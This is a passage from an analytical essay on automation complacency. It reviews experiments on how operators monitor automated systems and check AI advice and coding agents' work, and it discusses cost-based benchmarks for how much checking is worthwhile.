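Bagheri and Jamieson compared real people with the benchmark using eye movements from their own repeat of the 1993 experiment. As before, 24 people worked for two hours each, in twelve ten-minute blocks. The software's reliability stayed high for one group and low for another. For the other two groups it alternated, starting high for one and low for the other. An infrared camera recorded each person's gaze 30 times a second.

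People with the constant, highly reliable software again caught the smallest share of its failures. They also looked at the gauges significantly less than either the people whose software had constant low reliability or those whose software varied in reliability. Parasuraman's group had inferred poor monitoring from missed failures, and these eye movements support that inference. Unlike in 1993, the level of constant reliability mattered, but both experiments had only about six people in each subgroup.

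By the cost formula, the constant-high group divided its looks the most expensively of the four. The difference came from the gauges, because the groups did not differ reliably in what their looks at the tracking and fuel windows cost them. Three of the four groups were significantly worse than the optimum overall, including the people whose software was right only 56 per cent of the time. So falling short of this benchmark was normal, and the constant-high group merely fell further short. (Bagheri and Jamieson seem to have counted each person's blocks as separate observations in these comparisons, which makes six people look like more evidence than they are.)

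The constant-high group monitored the gauges less and less efficiently over the first three blocks, then began to improve. By the eighth block they were about as efficient as everyone else and were moving towards the optimum. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this pattern "does not support the attribution of poor monitoring performance to complacency", because they expected complacency to grow the longer people work with reliable automation. They took that expectation from a 2001 NASA report by Prinzel and colleagues.

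The data don't fully support that conclusion. Moray's definition doesn't require a complacent operator to get worse. By that definition, the constant-high group was complacent for roughly the first 70 minutes and then largely stopped being so. Bagheri and Jamieson allow that its behaviour "could be interpreted as evidence of complacent behavior", since the other groups showed that people could do better. The improvement is also uncertain. Across all four groups, a change over time as large as the one they saw would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

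The detection scores are harder to explain, because the constant-high group kept catching significantly fewer failures than the others even after its looking had caught up. The group would seem complacent for the full two hours if judged by its misses, but for little more than half that time if judged by its eye movements.

Uneven looking could explain the gap. The formula uses a person's average rate, so it gives the same result for someone who looks every five seconds and someone who looks six times in quick succession and then not for half a minute. The second person would miss many faults that last ten seconds. Alternatively, the group may have looked regularly enough but not recognised the faults it saw. Average rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

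Bagheri and Jamieson also questioned whether the gauges needed automating, since a person who followed their optimal sampling strategy would do well at all three tasks without the software. They suggested that less reliable automation might produce better monitoring, because people would find a failure more often when they looked. That is reasonable for the task battery but harder to apply to an airliner, whose makers would not accept more failures to improve the crew's monitoring.

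### Telling people what to expect

The people in these experiments knew that the software could fail, but not when it was likely to. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told operators how the automation's reliability depended on the context. These operators detected significantly more failures under constant, highly reliable automation, the condition in which people had previously done worst. Bagheri and Jamieson attributed the gain to operators dividing their attention more efficiently because they understood the automation better.

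They compared these operators with people from their earlier experiments, so some other difference between the groups might have contributed. Still, the theory of ideal checking predicts this result. An operator who doesn't know when failures are likely, such as after maintenance in the earlier illustration, has to spread her checks evenly, so she misses more failures for the same effort.

If information alone improves monitoring, then some of the original shortfall came from missing information, and "complacent" describes that part poorly. A defender of the term could reply that the information may have helped by making people less content as well as by showing them where to look. The experiment measured detection and eye movements, and neither measure can distinguish between these explanations.

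### Whether attention follows reliability

An ideal operator who wants to keep total losses low gives less attention to a system that fails less. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, tested whether real people do this. They gave 65 engineering students the task battery for three ten-minute blocks and tracked their eyes. In four of the five groups, a red light warned of gauge malfunctions but missed some, with a reliability between 68.75 and 93.75 per cent. The fifth group had no light.

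The students with the two most reliable alarms spent a small, steady share of their looking time on the gauges. Those with the least reliable alarm spent about as much time there as the students with no alarm, and their share grew from block to block. Their tracking was the best of any group in the first block but then slipped to the level of the others. Attention therefore moved in the direction an ideal operator's would.

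The next table gives the students' estimates of the alarm's reliability, along with the share of its misses that they caught. The last column is the calculated share of all malfunctions that student and alarm would catch together if the student answered every alarm.

| Alarm's reliability | Students' estimate | Alarm's misses that students caught | Malfunctions caught by student and alarm together |
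|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 67% | 75% | 92% |
| 75% | 72% | 71% | 93% |
| 87.5% | 80% | 58% | 95% |
| 93.75% | 87% | 51% | 97% |

In the third column, students with better alarms appear to monitor worse, although with 13 people in each group the differences were not statistically reliable. But in the last column, they miss fewer malfunctions in total. Onnasch and colleagues argue that researchers should judge the person and the alarm jointly, because the purpose of an alarm is to take over some of the watching. That supports Moray and Inagaki's complaint about judging people by their misses, but it does not show that the students with the best alarm looked often enough, because nobody calculated how often they should have looked.

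As a rough comparison, Bagheri and Jamieson's optimum gives the gauges about 23 per cent of all looks. The students in this experiment directed 30 per cent of their fixations (the pauses in which the eye takes in detail) at the gauges in the first two blocks and 34 per cent in the last, with no reliable difference between the groups. By that standard the students did not undersample, but those with the best alarm still missed about half of the malfunctions it failed to announce.

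Bagheri and Jamieson treated the four gauges as one window that a single look covers, although a person may need several fixations to check them all. This is an obvious weakness in the comparison, but the comparison also fits a pattern in the eye data. Students with reliable alarms spent less time on the gauges without making reliably fewer fixations there, so they may have been looking about as often, but more briefly.

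People can also give too much attention to an unreliable aid. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, describe a 2005 experiment in which Wickens and colleagues had people control simulated drones with an alarm that was 60 per cent reliable. When the alarm tended to miss events, people looked at the task it was meant to help with more than people without an alarm did, but they did worse at it. Such a poor alarm may have given them extra work and misled them about when to do it.

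In each of these experiments, participants worked with one level of reliability at a time, or with one that changed for the whole system. Foroughi and colleagues had 96 people simultaneously monitor displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable. Eye tracking showed that participants spread their attention about equally over the three throughout the session, and they detected failures about equally well at each level. Foroughi and colleagues call this system-wide trust, meaning that people start by trusting or distrusting a set of displays as a whole.

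Whether equal attention is a mistake depends on the benchmark. Equal attention is right if the aim is to catch the same share of failures on every display, for the same reason that Bagheri and Jamieson's optimum was the same at both reliabilities. But to keep total losses low, the operator should look more often at the least reliable display. Suppose each display handles 100 events, the three displays fail on 30, 15 and 5 of them, and the damage from a failure grows until someone notices it. By the square-root rule given earlier, an ideal operator would divide her looks 47, 33 and 19 per cent. Looking equally often at each display would raise her losses by only about 12 per cent.

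A person could reasonably accept a loss that small to avoid having to remember which display is which. So although people looked at the 70 per cent display less than a loss-minimising operator would, this is weak evidence that they were complacent about it.

### Checking a diagnostic aid

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Software keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions within limits, but now and then a valve sticks or leaks, or a sensor fails. A diagnostic aid then raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis and a recommended response. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which is hidden until she clicks on it and then visible for ten seconds. She also has to record the carbon dioxide level once a minute and click on an icon that appears at random.

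For each fault, the researchers worked out which readings a person has to see to know whether the diagnosis is right. Each participant's score was the share of those readings they opened before ordering a repair. The score would be 0 for someone who accepted every diagnosis without opening any of these readings, and 1, which the researchers treat as the benchmark, for someone who opened them all. The researchers cite Moray and Inagaki as the source of this approach.

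An early study in the series, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), had 24 participants, some of whom experienced failures of the aid during training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the rest, but neither group checked everything. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of participants accepted it, a mistake called a commission error, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012).

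In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, published the same year, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey changed the kind of failure that participants met in training. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten training faults. The others trained with a perfect aid and were only told that it might fail. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

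People who had experienced the silent failures in training monitored more closely than those who had only heard a warning. In the two minutes before a fault, when all seemed well, they opened about 19 readings a minute, against 14 for the warned group. The first time the aid stayed silent in the test, 18 per cent of them overlooked the fault until it became critical, compared with 80 per cent of the warned group. The next time, the figures were 18 and 22 per cent, so the warned group had learned from a single failure most of what the others had learned in training.

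It did not teach either group to check the diagnoses. Both groups opened only about 60 per cent of the readings they needed, and 17 of the 23 participants whose results counted (74 per cent) accepted the wrong diagnosis. The researchers had excluded one person for not following instructions, and later accounts sometimes give the figure as 75 per cent. An earlier experiment by the same research group had found the reverse, that wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more but did not make them watch more closely while the aid was silent.

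This is a problem for any definition of complacency that begins with a feeling. If self-satisfaction had been the cause, we would expect the shock of a missed alarm to make people more careful with everything the aid did, but they became more careful only about the part that had failed. An ideal operator would do much the same, since a faulty alarm is not strong evidence of a faulty diagnosis. The participants in this experiment distinguished between two functions of one aid, while those studied by Foroughi and colleagues treated three displays alike. People probably learn more easily from a failure they have experienced than from a difference in percentages.

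### Full verification as a benchmark

Checking everything is not the optimum that Moray asked for, because it doesn't account for how long a check takes, the consequences of a wrong repair, or how often the aid is wrong. The benchmark is the same whether the aid errs once in two diagnoses or once in a million.

A calculation with partly invented figures shows how much this matters. By the time the wrong diagnosis appeared, a participant who had trained with the perfect aid had seen it make 21 correct diagnoses in a row, ten in training and eleven in the test. If she began by thinking all error rates equally likely, she should put the chance that the next diagnosis is wrong at 1 in 23. Suppose a full check takes her 12 seconds, and accepting a wrong diagnosis delays her by 90 seconds, because the useless repair takes a minute and she then has to find the real fault. Accepting the diagnosis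 unchecked would delay her by 90/23 seconds on average, or about four, which is less than the 12 seconds a check takes, so she should not check if only time matters.

Checking is worthwhile only if a wrong repair is worse than losing 276 seconds (about four and a half minutes). In a real spacecraft, a wrong repair might kill the crew, so an ideal operator would check every time. But the participants were students at a computer, and the right benchmark depends on whether they should have considered the simulated danger or the actual inconvenience.

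The instructions partly settle this, because the researchers had warned everyone to cross-check the aid. Full verification is therefore a fair standard in the sense that people knew the rule, and the definition in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* allows for such a standard. People who skipped readings fell below it, but on the figures above they may not have fallen below the optimum.

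Participants also cannot exceed the benchmark. A participant who opened every reading for a diagnosis that hardly ever needed checking would score 1, the same as an ideal operator who had good reason to open them all. Moray would call the first participant sceptical, but the scale does not measure scepticism. Every departure from the benchmark therefore appears as complacency, and an average below 1 is almost guaranteed.

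The score also depends on which readings the researchers put on the list. In a later experiment with 56 students, 42 of whom had some version of the aid, Manzey and colleagues used one list of all the readings that could help to check a diagnosis and another of only those that were strictly necessary. As the session went on, people opened fewer of the helpful readings but kept opening about 93.5 per cent of the necessary ones. This decline counts as growing complacency only if people are judged by the longer list, because the readings they stopped opening were not necessary.

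People also seem to have weighed the effort of checking. They opened 98 per cent of the necessary readings when two were enough, but completed only 91 per cent of the steps when they also had to operate the controls to tell two faults apart. On these harder cases, people whose aid carried out the whole repair skipped the most steps. Under a benchmark that included the effort of checking, some of this skipping would be reasonable, but the difference between kinds of aid would be hard to justify, because the checks were the same for everyone.

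If all faults count equally, operators did better relying on the aid than working by hand, even though it misled some of them. In the three blocks when it was available, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and one wrongly. Operators who had it identified nearly all of the 18, and 57 per cent of them identified the one it got wrong, for an average of about 18.6 faults out of 19. Those who worked by hand averaged about 17.3.

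The score may be a poor measure of how far people were from ideal, but it still allows comparisons between people who faced the same faults. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had been opening 89 per cent of the readings, while those who accepted it had been opening only 49 per cent. The gap is large, though its exact size is uncertain because only six people rejected the diagnosis. It supports the ordinary idea that people who check less miss more errors.

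### Looking without seeing

Checking all the necessary readings did not always prevent errors. In the experiment with 56 students, 18 of the 42 who had an aid accepted its one wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They could probably have found the right answer, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

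On average, the people who were misled had opened as many of the necessary readings as those who were not. But when the diagnosis was wrong, the people who rejected it spent more time on each reading than they had before, while those who accepted it kept their usual pace. The extra time may be an effect of noticing the error, because people look longer at a number that puzzles them. During the earlier, correct diagnoses, the two groups had spent about the same time on each reading, so an observer could not have told beforehand who would be misled.

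A person can open the right readings and still accept an aid's wrong diagnosis for at least two reasons. She may see the contradiction and decide that the aid is more likely to be right, or she may look at the readings without taking them in. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tried to distinguish these with 88 students. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, which was wrong, the program stopped, and the researchers asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

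Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened everything they needed. Four of the other five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low, and the fourth could not recall how two critical readings compared. The fifth student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

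The share of misled people who had checked everything varies a good deal between the Berlin experiments:

| Experiment | People with the aid | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Had checked everything first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | About 20% of them |
| Manzey and colleagues | 42 | 18 | 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 | 11 | 5 |

Across the two later experiments, 16 of the 29 people who were misled had looked at everything they needed to. These numbers are small, but one or two careless participants could not explain them.

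In the 88-student experiment, half of the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of these 44, 2 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the other 44. The number of correct diagnoses before the final error made no detectable difference. Six students were misled after a run of five correct diagnoses, and five were misled after a run of twenty. Students' trust in the aid took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover from the early failure, but they did not go back to checking less, so their reported trust was a poor guide to how much they checked.

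The evidence for looking without seeing has a weakness, because students answered the questions after making their decision. Those who noticed that the nitrogen flow was low had just used that fact to reject the diagnosis, so they would naturally remember it. Those who accepted the diagnosis might have taken in the number, misjudged its importance, and then reported what a system with the supposed fault ought to show. Their answers cannot separate this failure of reasoning or memory from a failure to take in the number. Asking the same questions after some of the correct diagnoses would have shown how much people usually take in.

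Experiments on monitoring, as opposed to checking advice, give mixed evidence for the attention account. In their 2005 study of air traffic controllers, Metzger and Parasuraman found that those who missed a conflict had looked less at the radar display than those who caught it, as that account predicts. But Reichenbach and colleagues liken their own result to a 1997 study in which Duley and colleagues displayed the automated gauges on top of the tracking task. This put the gauges directly in front of anyone doing the tracking, yet detection of the automation's failures did not improve. If people had been missing failures only because they were looking elsewhere, moving the gauges should have fixed the problem.

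These results are a problem for any definition of complacency based on how often an operator looks, including Moray's. A student who opened every reading and then accepted a wrong diagnosis checked exactly as the benchmark prescribes, so she is eutactic and, by such a definition, not complacent. But an observer who saw her click through the readings without taking any of them in would probably call her more complacent than someone who skips a check for lack of time.

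Moray's side could accept the result and say that she had a different problem that needs another name. That keeps the definition clear and easy to apply to an eye-tracking record, but it leaves out much of what worries people about complacency. In the two later Berlin experiments, it would leave out more than half of the people who were misled.

Alternatively, a benchmark could specify what an operator has to take in as well as where she has to look. Senders's older theory allows for this, because its ideal observer looks at a dial for as long as it takes to read it to the required precision. A glance that yields no information therefore does not count as a sample. By this benchmark, the student who saw the nitrogen reading but could not say that it was low would be undersampling, even though her clicks were perfect.

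Monitoring is much harder to measure if it includes taking in what one looks at. A camera or a log shows where someone looked, but not what she took in. The easiest evidence that she took in nothing is that she missed the failure, but a researcher who relied on it would again be inferring poor monitoring from a miss, which is what Moray and Inagaki objected to. The recall test avoids this because researchers ask about the readings separately from the decision. To use it as a benchmark, they would have to stop people at unpredictable moments, including many when nothing was wrong, and find out how much a good operator can normally report.

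## Benchmarks for checking the work of AI systems

Researchers who study how people use advice from AI systems face the difficulty that Moray and Inagaki raised. They usually count reliance on an AI as appropriate if the person accepts its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. By that definition, anyone who accepts a wrong answer has relied too much, even if she had good reasons to accept it.

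### A rational agent with the same information

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, proposed a benchmark that doesn't depend on how each case turned out. They compare people with an imaginary rational agent who sees the same case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer. The agent knows how often the person and the AI are each right on cases of that kind and picks the answer with the better expected payoff.

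In a hypothetical example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right 90 per cent of the time on 50 questions of a recognisable kind and 30 per cent of the time on the other 50.

| Who decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Someone who always takes the AI's answer | 60 |
| The rational agent, who takes the AI's answer on the first 50 questions only | 80 |
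| A rational agent who has to take the AI's answer 60 times | 76 |
| A real person who takes it 60 times, 20 of them on the wrong kind of question | 64 |

The baseline here is always taking the AI's answer, because always taking the person's would give only 40 correct answers. Combining the person's answers with the AI's can add at most 20 correct answers, which is the gap between the baseline and the rational agent.

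The real person takes the AI's answer 60 times when 50 would be best. This over-reliance loses her only 4 correct answers (80 − 76), which Guo and colleagues call the reliance loss. She loses another 12 (76 − 64), the discrimination loss, because she can't tell which questions the AI gets right. Telling her to trust the AI less would address only the reliance loss.

The rational agent also accepts 5 wrong answers from the AI and rejects 15 right ones. By the usual definition, the agent has misjudged the AI 20 times, although nobody with the same information could do better. Moray and Inagaki similarly argue that even an operator who monitors a system optimally will miss some failures.

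Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions and found, as originally reported, that people accepted the AI's answers more often than was ideal. This excess accounted for very little of their loss, though. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to distinguish the cases where the AI's answer should be accepted from those where it shouldn't. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational agent gained little from the participants' answers.

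The benchmark also has a hindsight problem. When every case is different, as with written reviews, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on cases of a given kind. Guo and colleagues therefore let the rational agent learn from the outcomes in the data for their main estimates. This in effect gives the agent the right answers and makes real people look worse. The researchers repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which avoids the problem, and reached the same conclusions.

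Later work has kept the distinction between accepting more advice and judging it better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so participants would have scored 75 per cent by accepting all its advice. The share of advice they handled correctly, by accepting it when right or rejecting it when wrong, rose from 61.8 per cent with the plainest display to 66.9 per cent with the fullest, but only because they accepted more of it. Overall, they rejected about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the right advice.

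Two other papers measure the information itself. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much useful information people's and AIs' decisions leave unused. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of an AI's advice as the amount it would reduce the losses of someone who combined it optimally with what she already knew.

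All of this concerns how well people use information. Guo and colleagues' agent takes in information without spending any time on it. Real reviewers need time to do this, so a benchmark for how often they should check has to account for the time checking takes.

### When a check is worth its cost

A reviewer should check an output when

error probability × chance that the check finds the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

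Suppose 2 per cent of an AI's outputs contain an error, a check finds 80 per cent of errors, an undetected error costs 500 and a check costs 5. A check then saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 on average, which is more than it costs, so the operator should check. If only 0.5 per cent of outputs contain an error, a check saves 2, which is less than it costs, so the operator should accept the outputs unchecked, even though some errors will get through. A check saves exactly what it costs when the error rate is 1.25 per cent.

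| Errors per 1,000 outputs | Total cost if she checks everything | Total cost if she checks nothing | Errors the ideal reviewer lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 5 | 5,500 | 2,500 | 5 |

The ideal reviewer lets through more errors from the better AI than from the worse one, so here too the number of misses is a poor measure of how well someone checked.

The answer also depends on which checks are available. Suppose a quick skim costs 1 and finds half of the errors. At the 2 per cent error rate, the net gain is 4 from a skim and 3 from a full check, so the ideal reviewer skims. At 0.5 per cent, a skim still has a net gain of 0.25, so she should skim those outputs too.

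*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a fuller model on the same idea. The worker chooses how much effort to put into checking, and each extra unit of effort finds fewer errors than the last. When she finds an error, she has to redo the work and may get it wrong herself. If redoing it costs her 100 and she succeeds three times in four, finding an error is worth 0.75 × 500 − 100 = 275. At the 2 per cent rate, a full check now saves only 4.40, which is less than its cost.

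Some users already reason roughly this way. In the interviews for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they decided whether to verify a chatbot's answer based on the expected consequences of an error. Ethics guidance for lawyers is similar. Under Opinion 512, quoted in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may verify less if earlier testing gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

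### How people check AI agents

AI agents edit files and run commands, which gives people far more to check than a single piece of advice does. Most of the data on how people check this work come from programming. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers followed the agent's work in real time for 84 per cent of their prompts, and tested or debugged by hand on 21 of 33 problems.

That close attention seems to loosen with experience. By default, Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, people interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns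 instead of 5. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one message from the user.)

Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions. Also, not every interruption corrects a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing context or corrections, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow or doing too much.

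People who know their subject also check in less often relative to the amount of work done. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt led to about 5 actions by the agent when it came from a novice and about 12 when it came from an expert. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a separate collection of sessions from open-source developers, users interrupted agents in 4.5 per cent of turns but pushed back on their output in 45.7 per cent.

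Users seem much less demanding when they approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests for single actions but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

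Of the 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 56 per cent said they inspected the code changes an agent had made, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews for 71 per cent of the changes that agents had submitted on GitHub, a code-hosting site. People took part in only about 42 per cent of those reviews, and AI tools did the rest alone.

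Maintainers can still be strict. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that they accepted 41 per cent of agents' submissions and 80 per cent of people's in the same five projects. Much of the gap exists because people often merge their own work without anyone else's approval. Once another person had approved a submission, maintainers accepted about 95 per cent, whether it came from an agent or a person.

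### Undersampling or sensible delegation

These field data are not enough to distinguish undersampling from sensible delegation. Calculating the benchmark requires the error rate, the detection rate, the loss from a missed error and the effort of checking, and logs of approvals and interruptions contain none of these. The logs also don't show whether the user looked. If 3 per cent of an agent's requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of all requests, but so would a careless one who refused 3 per cent at random. Similarly, Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65 per cent of the agent's lines when it wrote virtually all the code, against 56 per cent when they shared the writing, and say this could reflect better output or less scrutiny.

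Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command comes closer, because the researchers knew which request was bad. By the same reasoning as for the life-support aid, a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests should put the chance that the next is dangerous at 1 in 52. If reading a request takes five seconds and reveals 80 per cent of dangers, it is worthwhile whenever a dangerous command would lose her more than about five and a half minutes, as it easily could on a real project. But the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so their failure to read the requests is weak evidence of what they would do at work.

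Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) also controlled the error rate in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the supplied checks on two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect on the other two. Half of the code that passed at first was therefore wrong. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

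Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. If five more minutes of checking would find 80 per cent of defects, and half of the code is defective, the extra time is worthwhile as long as a missed defect would waste more than 12.5 minutes. By working programmers' standards, this is fairly good evidence of undersampling. However, participants didn't know the defect rate. After they saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, though their confidence barely changed.

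The same experiment shows why activity logs are a poor measure of checking. People who caught a defect spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it, probably because they were reading and thinking. A log that counts keystrokes and clicks would make the better reviewers look less involved.

### Where the benchmark breaks down

The benchmark in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) assumes that the AI's accuracy is known, but in practice people have to estimate it from cases that a human has verified. A reviewer who stops checking because errors are rare also stops collecting evidence of how rare they are. With the figures in the illustration, she would need about 300 consecutive checks with no errors found to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1.25 per cent. Those checks would cost her about 1,500, and a new version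 of the AI could make the result obsolete. A sensible reviewer therefore keeps checking a random sample, even when each check costs more than the errors it is expected to prevent.

Just over half of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said that problems in plausible-looking code were hard to spot. If a check finds only 20 per cent of errors, it saves 2 at the 2 per cent error rate, and under the rule the reviewer should skip it. She may still need a different check, such as running the code on unusual inputs, and measuring only how often she checked would not show this.

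**Clustered errors.** An average error rate of 0.5 per cent can hide a group of difficult tasks. Suppose that a tenth of the outputs have an error rate of 4.1 per cent and the rest 0.1 per cent. A check saves 16.40 on a difficult task and 0.40 on any other, so she should check every difficult task and none of the others. If she can't recognise the difficult tasks in advance, one error is a reason to check the next few outputs more closely. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues may have briefly done something like this. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

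**Losses that fall on others.** Like an operator with little at stake, a reviewer who bears only a small part of the loss may rationally accept outputs that her employer would want checked. Huang and colleagues show that this can happen without bias or misplaced trust. In their model, a worker who becomes slightly worse at finding errors can switch abruptly from checking to accepting everything, and a more accurate AI can leave the employer worse off because some workers stop checking.

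## The charge that complacency is a folk model

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, doubted that complacency is worth measuring. It was their main example of an everyday notion that researchers had come to treat as a scientific one. Anyone who calculates how often an operator should check a gauge, or how often a programmer should check an AI agent's code, assumes that complacency is worth measuring.

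The name "folk model" recalls "folk psychology", philosophers' term for the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs, wishes and feelings. "He slammed the door because he was angry" is such an explanation, and for most purposes it is good enough. Dekker and Hollnagel objected to such explanations in human factors because they relabel behaviour without breaking it into measurable parts, no evidence can count against them, and people extend them to situations they were never meant to cover.

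### One label for another

A useful definition breaks a large, vague term into smaller things that researchers can measure. Dekker and Hollnagel objected that folk models replace it with another large, vague term instead. SKYbrary's article on complacency lists seven such substitutes from the literature, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction and a loss of situation awareness (roughly, of knowing what is going on around you). The Flight Safety Foundation's 2010 article uses four, describing complacent pilots as over-relying on the automation, trusting it excessively, being overconfident in it and being uncritical of it. It is hard to see what any of these four descriptions adds to the others.

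If the investigator of the storage-tank incident replaced "complacent" with "overconfident", he would know no more about the four minutes in which the temperature climbed. He would learn more by asking what the delay alone doesn't show, such as when the operator last looked at the display. These questions can be answered, and the answers might clear her.

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) broke the problem down this way. They had studied specialists who read mammograms with software that marks possible cancers. The software reduced some readers' mistakes on some cases and increased others', and it could make decisions worse even for readers who said they mistrusted it. Alberdi and colleagues suggested three ways a reader could come to miss more cancers. She may search less of the image. She may give the software's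 marks more weight than its designers intended, for instance by dropping a case she had already decided to recall. Or she may become less cautious about borderline features that the software hasn't marked.

Factors other than contentment can make a reader search an image less. Making the software catch more cancers usually makes it mark more harmless spots too. The reader has to consider every mark, so she may run out of time to search the rest of the image. She isn't relying on the software at all. A hospital that blamed her misses on complacency would probably send her for training, when it needed software with fewer false marks.

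Accident summaries differ in the same respect. In a list of accidents, MITRE, an American research organisation, describes a Delta jet that landed short in fog at Boston in July 1973 with its crew preoccupied by questionable information from the flight director, an instrument that shows pilots how to steer. For a Scandinavian Airlines accident at New York in February 1984, MITRE cites complacency and over-reliance on automatic systems. Readers of the Boston entry know where the crew's attention was and can go on to ask what was wrong with the flight director, but they can't tell from the New York entry what anyone was doing.

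Some substitutes can be tested, though. Researchers can measure overconfidence separately from monitoring by asking people how sure they are and comparing their answers with how often they are right. An explanation based on overconfidence could then be shown to be wrong. The complaint is fair when the substitute has no measure of its own.

### A verdict that no evidence can refute

Dekker and Hollnagel cite Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false. The claim that an operator was complacent often fails that test. The clearest example is Singh, Tiwari and Singh's definition of complacency as failing to detect a malfunction, which makes it circular to say that an operator missed a failure because she was complacent.

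Looser definitions can also make the charge of complacency impossible to disprove. If an operator missed a failure and had hardly looked at the display, the accuser can call her complacent. If she had looked at it a minute earlier, he can say she looked without paying attention, which also counts as complacency. If she caught the failure, he can say that she may have been lucky and that her complacency will make her miss a later one.

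The reasoning can also be circular. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, quotes an exchange by John Flach, an early critic of that concept. In it, someone lost situation awareness because she was complacent, and the evidence that she was complacent is that she lost situation awareness. Dekker aimed this at Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model of complacency. That seems unfair to their working definition, which requires monitoring below some standard as well as a bad result. An investigator can avoid the circularity by checking the monitoring separately instead of inferring it from the result.

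The folk-model charge is weaker against experiments than against judgments that a particular operator was complacent. The attention account's main prediction could have failed when it was tested in 1993, and Thackray and Touchstone reported a result that contradicted their expectations.

But these predictions were about automation and workload, and could be made without knowing whether the participants felt contented. Dekker and Hollnagel could accept all the experimental results and still ask what the word "complacency" adds, a question that defenders of the construct later addressed in print.

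### Stretching the term

The Yerkes–Dodson law is a well-known case of overgeneralisation in psychology, and Dekker and Hollnagel cite the original paper. In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave mice electric shocks of different strengths and measured how quickly the animals learned to tell two passages apart. When the passages were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with medium-strength shocks. Textbooks later turned this into a general curve on which people perform best when they are neither under-stimulated nor overstressed.

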